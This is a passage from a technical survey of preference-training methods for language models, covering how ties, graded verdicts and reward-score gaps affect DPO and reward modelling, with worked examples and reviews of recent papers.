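| Davidson, ties added | 67.1 | 13.3 | 67.2% | 9.9 |

Before preference training, the models scored 61.6 and 37.5%. The table omits one DPO run that scored 67.7 on translation by generating repetitive text about three times too long, which BLEURT did not penalize.

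Adding ties to ordinary DPO kept the policy closer to its starting point but made it worse at the task, while modelling the ties kept it close without hurting task performance. The advantage was in efficiency more than peak performance, since DPO on clear pairs and the Davidson version both reached a best summary win rate of 71.5%, at a KL above 50. With 256 summaries, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points. On a small French–English translation set, the best scores of all four methods were between 76.4 and 76.6.

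Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every tied pair gave a more direct test of forced labels. Ordinary DPO's win rate rose from 58.6% to 60.9%, so the forced direction evidently carried no useful information. At the same $\beta$, the Rao–Kupper version reached 68.0% and the Davidson version 68.8%.

The implicit rewards on new Chinese–English pairs show what dropping ties does to the fitted gaps. These are means and standard deviations at $\beta=0.1$:

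| Training | Gap on clear pairs | Gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, ties added | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, ties added | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, ties added | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

After training on clear pairs alone, the policy strongly preferred one of two nearly equal translations, and which one it preferred was close to random. Its preference gaps on tied pairs averaged near zero only because large positive and negative values cancelled. The tie-aware versions produced narrow gaps on individual tied pairs. This is the best evidence here that ties restore part of the scale, although it covers only one metric and one language pair.

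Guo and colleagues independently tested a Rao–Kupper version of DPO, which they call TODO, usually with $\alpha=0.5$. They held the training set at 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, so ties replaced clear pairs. As the share of ties rose from 0 to 30%, a Mistral-7B model's score on MT Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, fell from 6.46 to 6.14 with DPO and from 6.74 to 6.24 with TODO. For Llama 3-8B, TODO scored highest with 20% ties.

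The Mistral result complicates the case for ties, because TODO's advantage over DPO was largest when the data contained no ties. Without ties, TODO is DPO with a constant subtracted from every gap, so some of its benefit must come from that constant. The same may be true of the results of Chen and colleagues, whose tie-aware runs always included ties.

Ties declared by people gave a better result than ties inferred from equal GPT-4 scores. On Chatbot Arena votes, making 17% of the training pairs ties raised TODO's accuracy on test pairs from 76.8% to 78.5% at $\alpha=0.1$, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. On UltraFeedback, which used the GPT-4 scores, making 20% of the pairs ties lowered TODO's accuracy from 77.2% to 76.4% and DPO's from 76.4% to 75.0%. The UltraFeedback test set has 1,500 pairs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1 point, so none of these changes is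 large.

The threshold in these experiments is better understood as a training setting than as a measurement of the judge. At $\alpha=0.1$, no pair can tie more than 5% of the time under the Rao–Kupper model. The tie rate in the Arena data is far higher, at 17%, yet $\alpha=0.1$ gave the highest accuracy there. Results changed little between $\alpha=0.1$ and $0.5$, and at $1.2$ training diverged on three of four datasets.

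### From ties to grades

Some judges also report how strongly they prefer a response, for instance "slightly better" or "much better". The Rao–Kupper idea extends naturally to such verdicts. Instead of one threshold on each side of zero there are several, and the verdict depends on where the perceived difference falls. If verdict $k$ covers the range from $\zeta_k$ to $\zeta_{k+1}$, then

$$P(\text{verdict }k)=\sigma(\Delta-\zeta_k)-\sigma(\Delta-\zeta_{k+1}).$$

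Statisticians call this an ordered logit model, a form of ordinal regression, meaning regression for outcomes that have an order but no fixed spacing.

Suppose the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. A perceived difference above 2 is "much better", one between 0.5 and 2 is "slightly better", and the middle range is a tie. For 100 verdicts and known thresholds, the standard error of the estimated gap is:

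| True gap | Chance of "much better" | Standard error, hard labels | Standard error, graded verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 2.0 | 0.75 |

Grades help most when the gap between two responses is wide. At a gap of 3, fewer than 5 in 100 hard labels favor the weaker response, but about 27 in 100 graded verdicts fall short of "much better", and their number can be used to estimate the gap. At a gap of 6, the chance that all 100 graded verdicts are identical is only 16%.

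Nobody knows in advance how many units of log-odds "slightly better" corresponds to. Earlier methods for training reward models set the value by hand, using margins such as 0, 1, 2 and 3 for four strengths of preference. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learn the thresholds together with the reward model. They used HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two sets of human comparisons with seven levels from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better).

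Learned thresholds do not always fix the scale. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training pair in the correct range, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, which approaches zero without reaching it. DPO diverges in a similar way on labels without upsets. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent the divergence with a penalty on large thresholds, which then determines the overall scale for such data. Unlike hard labels, the grades still limit how wide one gap can be relative to another, and a developer can correct a factor common to all the gaps by adjusting $\beta$.

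On HelpSteer3 validation data, a Llama-3.1-8B reward model predicted the exact level for about 55% of pairs and came within one level for about 85%. On 448 HelpSteer2 test pairs, it was exact for 29.7% and within one level for 72.5%. Coming within one level isn't very demanding, since always answering "tie" would do so 43% of the time if all seven levels were equally common. But reward models trained with hand-set margins, weights or soft labels, and given thresholds afterwards, came within one level for only 37% to 49% of the test pairs, so learning the thresholds during training made a real difference.

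The gain in ranking accuracy was less consistent. The main version of the method had the highest average in 7 of 12 comparisons with the other methods, across two datasets, three base models and two benchmarks. On one benchmark it made 282 errors, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model made 433. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average size of an error, measured as the score gap in the wrong direction, fell by 87%. That figure is hard to interpret because the method's threshold penalty compresses its scores, and the ordinary model has no such penalty.

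In another test, they randomly moved every training label one level up or down. The benchmark average barely changed, from 0.843 to 0.846. They interpret this as robustness to noise, but it also suggests that a ranking benchmark is barely sensitive to the finer grades. A separate test is needed to check whether the recovered gaps are the right size.

The method assumes that one score per response explains every verdict, so it can't represent a cycle. It also assumes that "slightly better" covers the same range of score differences for every prompt and every judge. If a judge calls a poem "much better" for a difference that would earn "slightly better" in arithmetic, the learned thresholds will be a compromise between the two. Humans made the judgments in both datasets, so the results don't show whether an AI judge uses such grades consistently.

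Afsharrad and colleagues outline an extension to DPO but leave it to future work. Using the implicit-reward gap $d$ in the ordered logit model would give the middle grades finite targets, even with one label per pair. With the thresholds above held fixed, the loss is lowest at $d=1.25$ for "slightly better", halfway between 0.5 and 2, and at $d=0$ for a tie. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so its optimal gap is still infinite.

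## When losing the scale changes which policy is best

Recovering score gaps takes extra verdicts, ties or grades, which is worthwhile only if the gaps affect which policy a developer should prefer. In some uses they don't. For example, when a model writes 16 answers to a prompt and the user sees the one a reward model scores highest, only the order of the scores matters. The user sees the same answer whether the top three scores are 3, 2 and 0 or 3, 2.9 and 0.

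*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that because a reward model is used to find good responses, it only needs to rank them as the true reward would, even if the win probabilities it implies are wrong. The paper compares Bradley–Terry reward models with classifiers that look at one response at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. Each model picked the best of 500 responses, and a separate "golden" reward model, which had also supplied the training labels, scored the picks. The classifiers generally did better across six base models and two datasets, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

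Picking the best of 500 requires only their order, so the experiment doesn't show that order is enough to train a policy. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy depends on the gaps between scores even for a single prompt. The gaps also affect how fast reinforcement learning works. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward model's scores over the initial policy's responses. Multiplying every score by 0.01 leaves the ranking unchanged but makes $V$ 10,000 times smaller and the bound about 22 times larger.

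Developers can remove a common factor like that by normalizing the scores. Normalization doesn't help if a reward model ranks everything correctly but gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that training a policy on such a model can be arbitrarily slower than training it on a much less accurate model that spreads those scores out. They also found that training on a proxy reward with more widely spread scores could produce a better policy than training on the true reward.

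### One policy for many prompts

Even with no KL penalty and unlimited training time, order is enough only if the policy can give the best response to every prompt. A language model answers all prompts with the same weights, so a change that improves one answer can worsen another. Suppose a developer must choose between two policies that differ on two prompts, and consider two possible sets of scores:

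| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, policy 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| First set, policy 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Second set, policy 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Second set, policy 2 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 7.7 |

The four responses have the same order in both sets, even across prompts. Sun and colleagues set this condition for a good reward model, and ordinary preference data don't record this much. Yet policy 1 is better under the first set and policy 2 under the second.

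Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, define when one prompt's gain is another's loss. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the policy answers prompt $x$ correctly. A small training step that raises $p(x)$ changes $p(x')$ in proportion to

$$\kappa(x,x')=\langle\nabla p(x),\nabla p(x')\rangle,$$

the inner product of the two gradients with respect to the model's weights. If it is negative, the prompts interfere.

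Pass@1 is the chance $p$ that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight is. For any one prompt, both rise whenever $p$ rises, but across many prompts they can be maximised by different policies. Compared with pass@1, the gradient of pass@8 multiplies each prompt's contribution by $8(1-p)^7$, which is 3.8 for a prompt the model solves 10% of the time and less than a millionth for one it solves 90% of the time. Barakat and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to maximise pass@8 on mathematics problems. Over five runs, pass@8 on new problems rose by 1.65 percentage points and pass@1 fell by 2.40. By the end, the gradients of the two objectives pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.25. These modest changes came from weighting prompts differently, and a hard label doesn't record how much each prompt counts.

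### Identical data, different best models

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method using only hard labels can always find the best model. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. The developer has a consistent preference between models. Under standard axioms, this amounts to giving every response a value $r(x,y)$ and preferring the model with the higher total of $\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$ over all prompts and responses.
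2. The data record only which of two responses to the same prompt the developer prefers.
3. Training chooses from a limited set of models, which may not include one that is best on every prompt.
4. A successful method must find the best available model for any such preference and any such set.

Now suppose only two models are available, one better on the first prompt and the other better on the second. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. The developers produce the same dataset, so any method must return the same model for both, and it is the worse model for one of them.

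In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another improves two less important answers by 0.2 each. The labels record one win for the first model and two for the second. The labels would be the same if the medical correction were worth only 0.1, but then the second model would be better.

A related theorem in the same paper shows that two sets of values lead to the same preference between models exactly when multiplying one set by a single positive number, then adding a constant that may differ between prompts, gives the other. Not knowing these constants is therefore harmless, but not knowing a separate multiplier for each prompt is a problem, because the multiplier changes how much that prompt matters.

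The proof is valid, but its last premise is demanding. A method that works for nearly every plausible preference would still not satisfy it, and the theorem doesn't measure how bad a wrong choice would be. Whether the third premise holds is an empirical question. Whitfill and Slocum give evidence that training does make tradeoffs. They tracked 100 validation pairs during a DPO run, and 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the average loss fell.

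That figure is weaker evidence of a trade-off between pairs than it seems. Training usually starts from the reference policy, in which case a pair's loss can end higher only if the policy has moved towards the rejected response. The finding therefore means that the implicit rewards ranked 73% of the validation pairs correctly. Mistakes on new pairs are normal even without a trade-off, since some labels are wrong and some pairs differ from anything in training. For example, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on harmlessness comparisons alone, and it still moved towards the rejected response on about 33% of the held-out harmlessness pairs. Demonstrating a trade-off would require showing that correcting the misranked 27% makes other pairs worse.

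### How much the missing scale can cost

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) estimates how bad the chosen policy can be. In their account, a pretrained model already has several strategies for answering, and post-training only adjusts which one it uses for each query. The model can't tell some queries apart, so it has to treat them alike.

Their introductory example has three queries that the model can't distinguish and three strategies, of which it must pick one. These utilities fit the example:

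| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C has the highest total although it is not the best strategy for any query. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks the strategies by Borda count. With two points for each first place and one for each second, A gets 4, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so the fit selects A.

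A different rule for reading the comparisons wouldn't solve the problem. If C were worth 0.1 on each query instead of 0.9, every comparison would come out the same, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the best choice. A method that always picks A gets 2 instead of 2.7 when C is worth 0.9, and one that always picks C gets 0.3 instead of 2 when C is worth 0.1. If the model could recognize the third query, the order alone would be enough to find the best policy, which uses B there and A on the other two for a total of 3.

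The general theorem bounds distortion, which is the average utility of the best achievable policy divided by that of the policy the method produces. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model with $m$ strategies and any method that learns from comparisons, some set of utilities makes the distortion at least proportional to $\sqrt m$. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons of every pair of strategies on every query. The proof divides the queries into groups that any policy the model could learn treats almost alike, then picks utilities for which each group needs a different strategy.

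Distortion is a measure from voting theory of how far an election's outcome can fall short of the highest possible total benefit to voters. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) applies it to users who disagree. Zhao and colleagues treat queries as the voters, so the loss they describe occurs even if one person makes every comparison.

The theorem assumes there are far more queries than strategies or distinctions the model can make, which is plausible for a chatbot. But nobody knows how many strategies a real model has, or whether its behaviour divides into strategies at all, so $\sqrt m$ can't be used as a forecast. The bound also describes the worst set of utilities rather than a typical one. The ratio depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding 10 to every utility in the table changes no decision but lowers the ratio for picking A from 1.35 to 1.02.

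Zhao and colleagues partly answer this last objection by proving the bound for utilities between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 for each query. Because every query has the same total utility, the loss doesn't require some queries to be far more important than others, as it does in the medical example. It can arise just because the comparisons don't show whether a second-place strategy is nearly as good as the winner or nearly worthless.

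### Backtracking as a compromise

Zhao and colleagues argue that this hurts the training of reasoning models. A model that backtracks, rechecking and revising its steps, corrects some of its mistakes but writes longer answers. It can't reliably predict when backtracking will help, so it has to backtrack either often on all problems or rarely on all of them.

Suppose a direct strategy solves 70 of 100 problems, and backtracking solves the same 70 plus 20 more. A correct answer is worth 1, and backtracking's extra length subtracts 0.05 on every problem. Backtracking has a total utility of 85 and the direct strategy has 70. But a judge who compares the two answers to each problem prefers the direct one 80 times, because it is shorter on the 70 problems that both solve and the 10 that neither does. Training toward the majority preference would suppress the better strategy.

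To test whether judges behave this way, Zhao and colleagues took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases, whether it was given detailed instructions or only asked to pick the better response. It also classified most of the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's answers as serving no purpose.

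Both answers were correct in every pair, so the comparison leaves out the problems where backtracking determines whether the answer is correct. It supports the claim that judges penalize unnecessary backtracking, but it can't show how often that penalty outweighs the extra correct answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest having judges declare a tie unless one response is much better. In the example, this would produce 80 ties and 20 wins for backtracking. They expect it to work only where success has a few clear levels, such as right and wrong. A more general remedy is to collect a few numerical scores along with the comparisons. According to a result from voting theory, a number of scores proportional to $(\log m)^2$ is enough to keep the distortion below a constant.

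### Whether upsets reveal importance

Both impossibility arguments assume that the better response always wins. If the worse one sometimes wins, the win rates contain information about size. Whether this is the right information depends on how win rates relate to utility. Zhao and colleagues compare two relations,

$$P(1\text{ beats }2)=\frac{e^{u_1}}{e^{u_1}+e^{u_2}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(1\text{ beats }2)=\frac{u_1}{u_1+u_2},$$

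where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the utilities of the two responses. Both are Bradley–Terry models. In the exponential one the latent score is the utility itself, and in the linear one it is the logarithm of the utility.

In the exponential case, the log-odds of a win equal the difference in utility, so enough verdicts would show which queries matter most. In the linear case, even unlimited verdicts can't show this, because multiplying all the utilities for a query by the same number never changes a win probability. Suppose two responses have utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on an important query, and two others have utilities of 0.009 and 0.001 on a trivial one. The better response wins 90% of the time on both.

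For the linear case, Zhao and colleagues prove that the distortion can grow in proportion to $m$, which is worse than the $\sqrt m$ for comparisons without noise. The bound is larger because they no longer require the utilities to add up to 1 for each query, not because of the noise. Without that requirement, some queries can matter far more than others. Comparisons alone can't show which relation holds, because data that fit one also fit the other with different utilities.

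Whitfill and Slocum give a more intuitive reason to doubt that the frequency of a preference measures its importance. A response with an obvious spelling mistake would lose nearly every comparison with a corrected copy, and a response with dangerous medical advice would lose just as often to an accurate one. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore give the two improvements about the same score gap.

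Whitfill and Slocum measured importance separately by asking people how much they would pay to get the better of two responses, for more than 25,000 pairs. The amounts cluster more tightly around the middle and have thinner tails than a logistic distribution. Whitfill and Slocum count this against the Bradley–Terry model, but the model requires a logistic distribution only for the noise in judging a given pair, not for the gaps across different pairs. Two examples from their data are also weak evidence. People valued a full answer at 6.34 when the alternative was a spreadsheet error message, and one of two adequate explanations at only 0.13 over the other. The error message would presumably also lose far more often than the less preferred explanation, so frequency and importance agree in these examples. The spelling example is stronger evidence, even though it is hypothetical.

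For synthetic comparisons, the source of the upsets also matters. Labels sampled from a reward model's win probabilities can reveal only that model's own gaps. If the model learned from human choices, those gaps reflect how reliably people preferred a response, not how much the difference mattered. An AI judge's upsets may come from its sampling temperature or from position bias, neither of which has any evident connection to how much the difference matters.

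### How often training has to trade

The clearest evidence of trade-offs between objectives in DPO comes from Bhandari and colleagues, who trained on one objective and then another. The helpfulness and harmlessness data in HH-RLHF share fewer than 1% of their prompts. Even so, only 38.1% of helpfulness pairs moved in the right direction after training on harmlessness alone, and only 41.1% of harmlessness pairs did after training on helpfulness alone, where 50% would mean no overall change. Training on the other objective in a second stage raised that objective's figure to between 57% and 60%, but lowered the first objective's figure by 6 to 11 points.

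Other objectives didn't conflict in this way. Training for longer answers left coherence almost unchanged. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training moved 73.5% of harmlessness pairs in the right direction, and adding it after harmlessness training widened the average harmlessness gap. Where training on one objective did weaken another, their gradients were nearly perpendicular rather than opposed, so a developer who looked only for opposing gradients could miss the tradeoff. Bhandari and colleagues suspect that a more indirect drift of the weights caused these losses, but they measured only the small set of added weights they trained.

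DPO can also lower the probability of a chosen response. Razin and colleagues proved in *Unintentional Unalignment* that, when responses are one word long, training on pairs from other prompts can add to this decline.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers provides more examples:

- Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found that training on mathematics raised accuracy on a single attempt. But the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts fell below the original model's after about 300 steps. Correct solutions that the original model had written became less likely.
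- In *ReSI-Math* (2026), retraining a model on one problem raised its successes from 11 to 16 out of 16 attempts, but cut them from 64 to 23 out of 64 on a family of problems it had already mastered.
- *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports a sharp drop in chat performance when training on mathematics followed training on chat.
- *POPE* (2026) found that an easy problem held back progress on a hard one when the two were unrelated. The same mechanisms can help when problems are related.

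These results show that trades are common, though not universal. They don't show how often the sizes of the gaps would change the decision. If most improvements were about equally important, counting wins would usually pick the right policy. Whitfill and Slocum's smallest test gives direct evidence on this, because people also said which of two models they preferred overall. DPO favoured the preferred model 83% of the time, compared with 90% for a version trained on the amounts people would pay. The models differed on only three prompts, so the benefit could be much larger or smaller in full-scale training.

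A KL penalty creates a trade-off between prompts even when they don't interfere with each other, because it limits how far the policy can move in total. Suppose two prompts have two responses each, with reward gaps of 4 and 0.4, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$. The optimal policy gives the better responses probabilities of 0.98 and 0.60. A method trained only on which response won can't distinguish the two prompts. If it moves the policy equally far on both, with the same total KL divergence as the optimal policy, each better response gets a probability of 0.87. If the worse responses count as zero reward, the total reward is then 3.84 instead of 4.17, a loss of 8% even though one gap is ten times the other.

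### The case for discarding a proxy's scale

All of this assumes that the sizes of the discarded score gaps are correct. If a proxy's score gaps are arbitrary, or wrong in ways that a policy can exploit, discarding their sizes may do more good than harm.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that Bradley–Terry scores don't show diminishing returns. Suppose one response beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Few people would care about the difference, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably. But the log-odds differ by 2.3, so with $\beta=1$ the optimal policy raises the second response's probability, relative to the first's, by a factor of 10. They replace the score with

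$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the reference answer. This reduces the factor from 10 to 1.01. In their experiments, policies trained on the transformed scores improved more for the same KL divergence, while those trained on raw scores got worse once they had moved far from the starting policy.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a more severe failure in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and compared its answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. After adjustment for length, the model trained on raw reward-model scores won 0.1% of comparisons, while the model trained on $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, which lies between 0 and 1, won 70.8%.

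Most of that difference probably comes from limiting the size of the reward, not from changing the relative sizes of the gaps. Rescaling the scores linearly, using the lowest and highest scores seen so far, gave 67.0%, and at any given moment this keeps every ratio between gaps. A stronger KL penalty also helped. Fu and colleagues think large rewards destabilize the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward, and the benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. DPO also lacks a critic, so this is not a strong reason to prefer hard labels for DPO.

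Theory also gives a reason to distrust extreme scores. If a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, the highest scores are likely to reflect a large error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty can't prevent a policy from exploiting such errors. Hard labels limit the damage in one respect, because a response with an absurd score of 50 counts no more than any other winner. But a pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring of several candidates will still mark that response as chosen, because the error also ranks it first.

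The remedies proposed by Wang et al. and Fu et al. also need the original scores, because both compress large advantages over a reference answer while preserving smaller differences. A developer can't do this with only a record of which response won. Hard labels don't compress large advantages in the same way, because a pair in which the 99.9% response beats the 99% response counts as a win like any other, and DPO will keep widening the gap between them.

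Hard labels are the better choice when the proxy assigns larger gaps to less important differences. For example, few readers notice a wrong dose, but most notice a clumsy opening sentence. If a reward model valued correcting the dose at 0.1 and correcting the sentence at 3, training on those gaps would target a change in log-odds 30 times as large for the sentence as for the dose. Hard labels would at least give the two corrections equal weight.

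## Training methods that keep the score gaps

A pipeline that scores its responses already has the score gap for each pair, so it can use the gaps in training without collecting new labels. The simplest way is to use the gap to select or weight training pairs. A developer can also put the gap into the loss as an offset, a soft label or a regression target.

### Four losses

Write $s$ for the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and $d$ for the gap between their implicit rewards. DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(d)$, which doesn't contain $s$. These losses do:

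| Method | Loss on one pair |
|---|---|
| Weighting | $-w(s)\,\log\sigma(d)$ |
| Offset | $-\log\sigma(d-a(s))$ |
| Soft label | $-q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$, with $q=\sigma(\gamma s)$ |
| Regression | $(d-c\,s)^2$ |

Here $w$ and $a$ are increasing functions that the developer chooses, and $\gamma$ and $c$ convert score units into log-odds. Dropping every pair below some margin is a form of weighting that gives those pairs a weight of 0 and the rest a weight of 1.

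*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) introduced the offset loss under the name ODPO. It adds random noise to each implicit reward, so that $\sigma(d)$ is the probability that the chosen response has the higher noisy reward, and $\sigma(d-a)$ is the probability that its noisy reward is higher by more than $a$. The win probability in the Rao–Kupper model of ties has the same form, but with one threshold for all pairs.

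*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO; Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) computes soft labels from ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula. Preference distillation applies the same formula to a reward model's scores. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) credits preference distillation to a 2025 paper by Yun and colleagues. For each pair, the soft-label loss is the expected DPO loss when the label is sampled from the probability $q$.

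Several groups proposed the regression loss in 2024. REBEL uses it in rounds, with new responses in each round, while VCB and Fisch and colleagues' reward distillation use it on a fixed dataset. Whitfill and Slocum call their version CDPO (Cardinal Direct Preference Optimization) and take the targets from what people say they would pay for the better response. IPO is the special case in which every pair has the same target.

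### Where each loss stops

Take one pair with a score gap of 2, and set $\gamma$ and $c$ to 1, the weight to 2 and the offset to 2. The table gives each loss as the learned gap grows:

| Learned gap | DPO | Weighting | Offset | Soft label | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.127 | 0.693 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.627 | 1.313 | 0.432 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.254 | 0.693 | 0.365 | 0 |
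| 3 | 0.049 | 0.097 | 0.313 | 0.406 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.603 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00009 | 0.0003 | 1.192 | 64 |

The soft-label and regression losses are lowest at a gap of 2. The slope of the soft-label loss is $\sigma(d)-q$, which is zero when $d=\gamma s$. The other three losses keep falling as the gap widens, so training with an offset of 2 pushes the gap as far above 2 as it can.

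The offset still leaves a trace of the scale. In the simple case worked out earlier, with one pair, a separate logit for each response and small steps, plain DPO reaches a gap of 10 after a certain amount of training. The same calculation with an offset gives

$$e^{d-a}+d=e^{-a}+2\beta^2t,$$

so after the same amount of training, pairs with offsets of 1, 2 and 3 have gaps of about 11, 12 and 13. The differences between the gaps are right but their ratios are not, and the ratios are what determine how much one improvement should count against another. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 leave a fainter trace, with gaps of 10.0, 10.7 and 11.1.

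With soft labels or regression on all three pairs of the running example, the targets of 1, 2 and 3 are consistent (1 + 2 = 3), so a flexible policy can meet them all and reach the RLHF optimum. Fisch and colleagues prove this in general for the regression loss, even if the reward doesn't come from a Bradley–Terry model. But the proof requires that the training pairs cover every response the policy could write. If the pipeline keeps only the best and worst candidates, regression sets the gap between A and C to 3 but doesn't constrain B. Both losses also depend only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both probabilities can fall together, as with DPO.

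Soft labels and regression have the same target but different gradients. The soft-label gradient with respect to $d$ has magnitude $|q-\sigma(d)|$, which never exceeds 1, while the regression gradient is proportional to the remaining distance from the target. The soft-label loss is also flatter around wide targets, with a curvature of about 0.0025 near a gap of 6, compared with 0.105 near a gap of 2. If a policy can't meet every target, regression therefore gives the difference between gaps of 6 and 8 as much weight as the difference between 0 and 2, while soft labels give the first difference very little. Soft labels seem the better default when the targets come from a reward model, because its wide gaps are the least well measured.

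### Choosing the units

A soft label needs a value for $\gamma$. For a gap of 2, $\gamma=0.1$ gives a label of 0.55, $\gamma=1$ gives 0.88 and $\gamma=5$ gives 0.99995. If $\gamma$ is too small, the policy is trained as if every pair were nearly a tie, and if it is too large, the soft labels are almost the same as hard labels.

Only the ratio of the scaled score to $\beta$ matters, so if a developer copies $\beta$ from a DPO recipe and then changes the units of the scores, the effect is the same as changing $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, a score gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the higher-scored response over the other by about 485 million when the scores are scaled by $\gamma=1$, and by about 400 when $\gamma=0.3$.

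The natural way to match what people would choose is to calibrate $\gamma$ against their choices. If people prefer the higher-rated response in 65% of pairs that differ by 2 points, $\gamma$ should be $\log(0.65/0.35)/2$, or about 0.31 per point. Kim, Seo and colleagues instead tuned $\gamma$ for validation accuracy, which depends directly on getting the order right but only indirectly on getting the scale right. An example in their paper assigns a label of 0.95 to a 9-point difference and 0.7 to a 3-point difference, which also gives roughly 0.3 per point.

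Reward models score on such different scales that no default multiplier is safe. Kim, Yun and colleagues multiplied ArmoRM's scores by 100 before computing soft labels. On the ArmoRM prompt that Xiao and colleagues plotted, this raises the label from 0.502 to 0.69 for a pair of responses scoring one standard deviation above and below the mean. The same multiplier would turn nearly every label from Xiao and colleagues' Skywork scores into a hard 0 or 1.

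Whitfill and Slocum scaled their payments to have the same standard deviation as the gaps from Bradley–Terry models, so that a given $\beta$ would have about the same effect in both methods. All of these approaches use a single scaling factor for the whole dataset, so none corrects a proxy whose spacing varies from prompt to prompt.

### The results of 2024

Amini and colleagues tested ODPO on models that were already small or old at the time. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and GPT-Neo 2.7B to avoid toxic text, using scores from classifiers, and plotted each run's reward against its KL divergence from the starting model. ODPO's advantage was largest when data were scarce. With 5,000 pairs of reviews, every run on the frontier (the runs that no other run beat on both measures) used ODPO. In the toxicity task, ODPO runs made up the whole frontier with 8,000 or 9,000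 pairs, but only 57% of it with 10,000.

"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" (ODPO) sets the offset to the logarithm of the score gap. The loss becomes $\log(1+s\,e^{-d})$, where $s$ is the score gap and $d$ is the difference in implicit reward between the two responses. Once the policy has learned a pair, this is almost exactly $s$ times the DPO loss, so the method is close to weighting each pair by its gap. In the review task, scores ran from 0 to 2, and a gap below 1 made the offset negative. A pair with a gap of 0.1 began training with a gradient weight of 0.09 instead of DPO's 0.5, while a pair with a gap of 1.9 began with 0.66. Much of the benefit may therefore come from nearly ignoring pairs with small gaps.

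The ablations fit that reading. Using the raw gap as the offset also beat DPO, but it reached a reward of about 0.8 only at a KL divergence of about 1, while the logarithm reached that reward at 0.4. The ablations did not include a constant offset, which matters because Guo and colleagues, in their work on ties, improved DPO by subtracting a constant from every gap. On summaries of Reddit posts, with offsets from human quality ratings, GPT-4 preferred ODPO to DPO 48% to 62% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature. Each percentage is based on 100 prompts, so only the 62% is clearly above an even split.

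Kim, Seo and colleagues compared soft labels with DPO on two datasets. One was UltraFeedback with GPT-4's ratings. The other was SHP, where the score of a forum answer is its upvotes minus its downvotes. They also tried the cheaper alternative of training DPO only on pairs above a minimum gap. These are the MT-Bench scores of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, with the share of pairs kept:

| Training | UltraFeedback | SHP |
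|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.84 | 6.84 |
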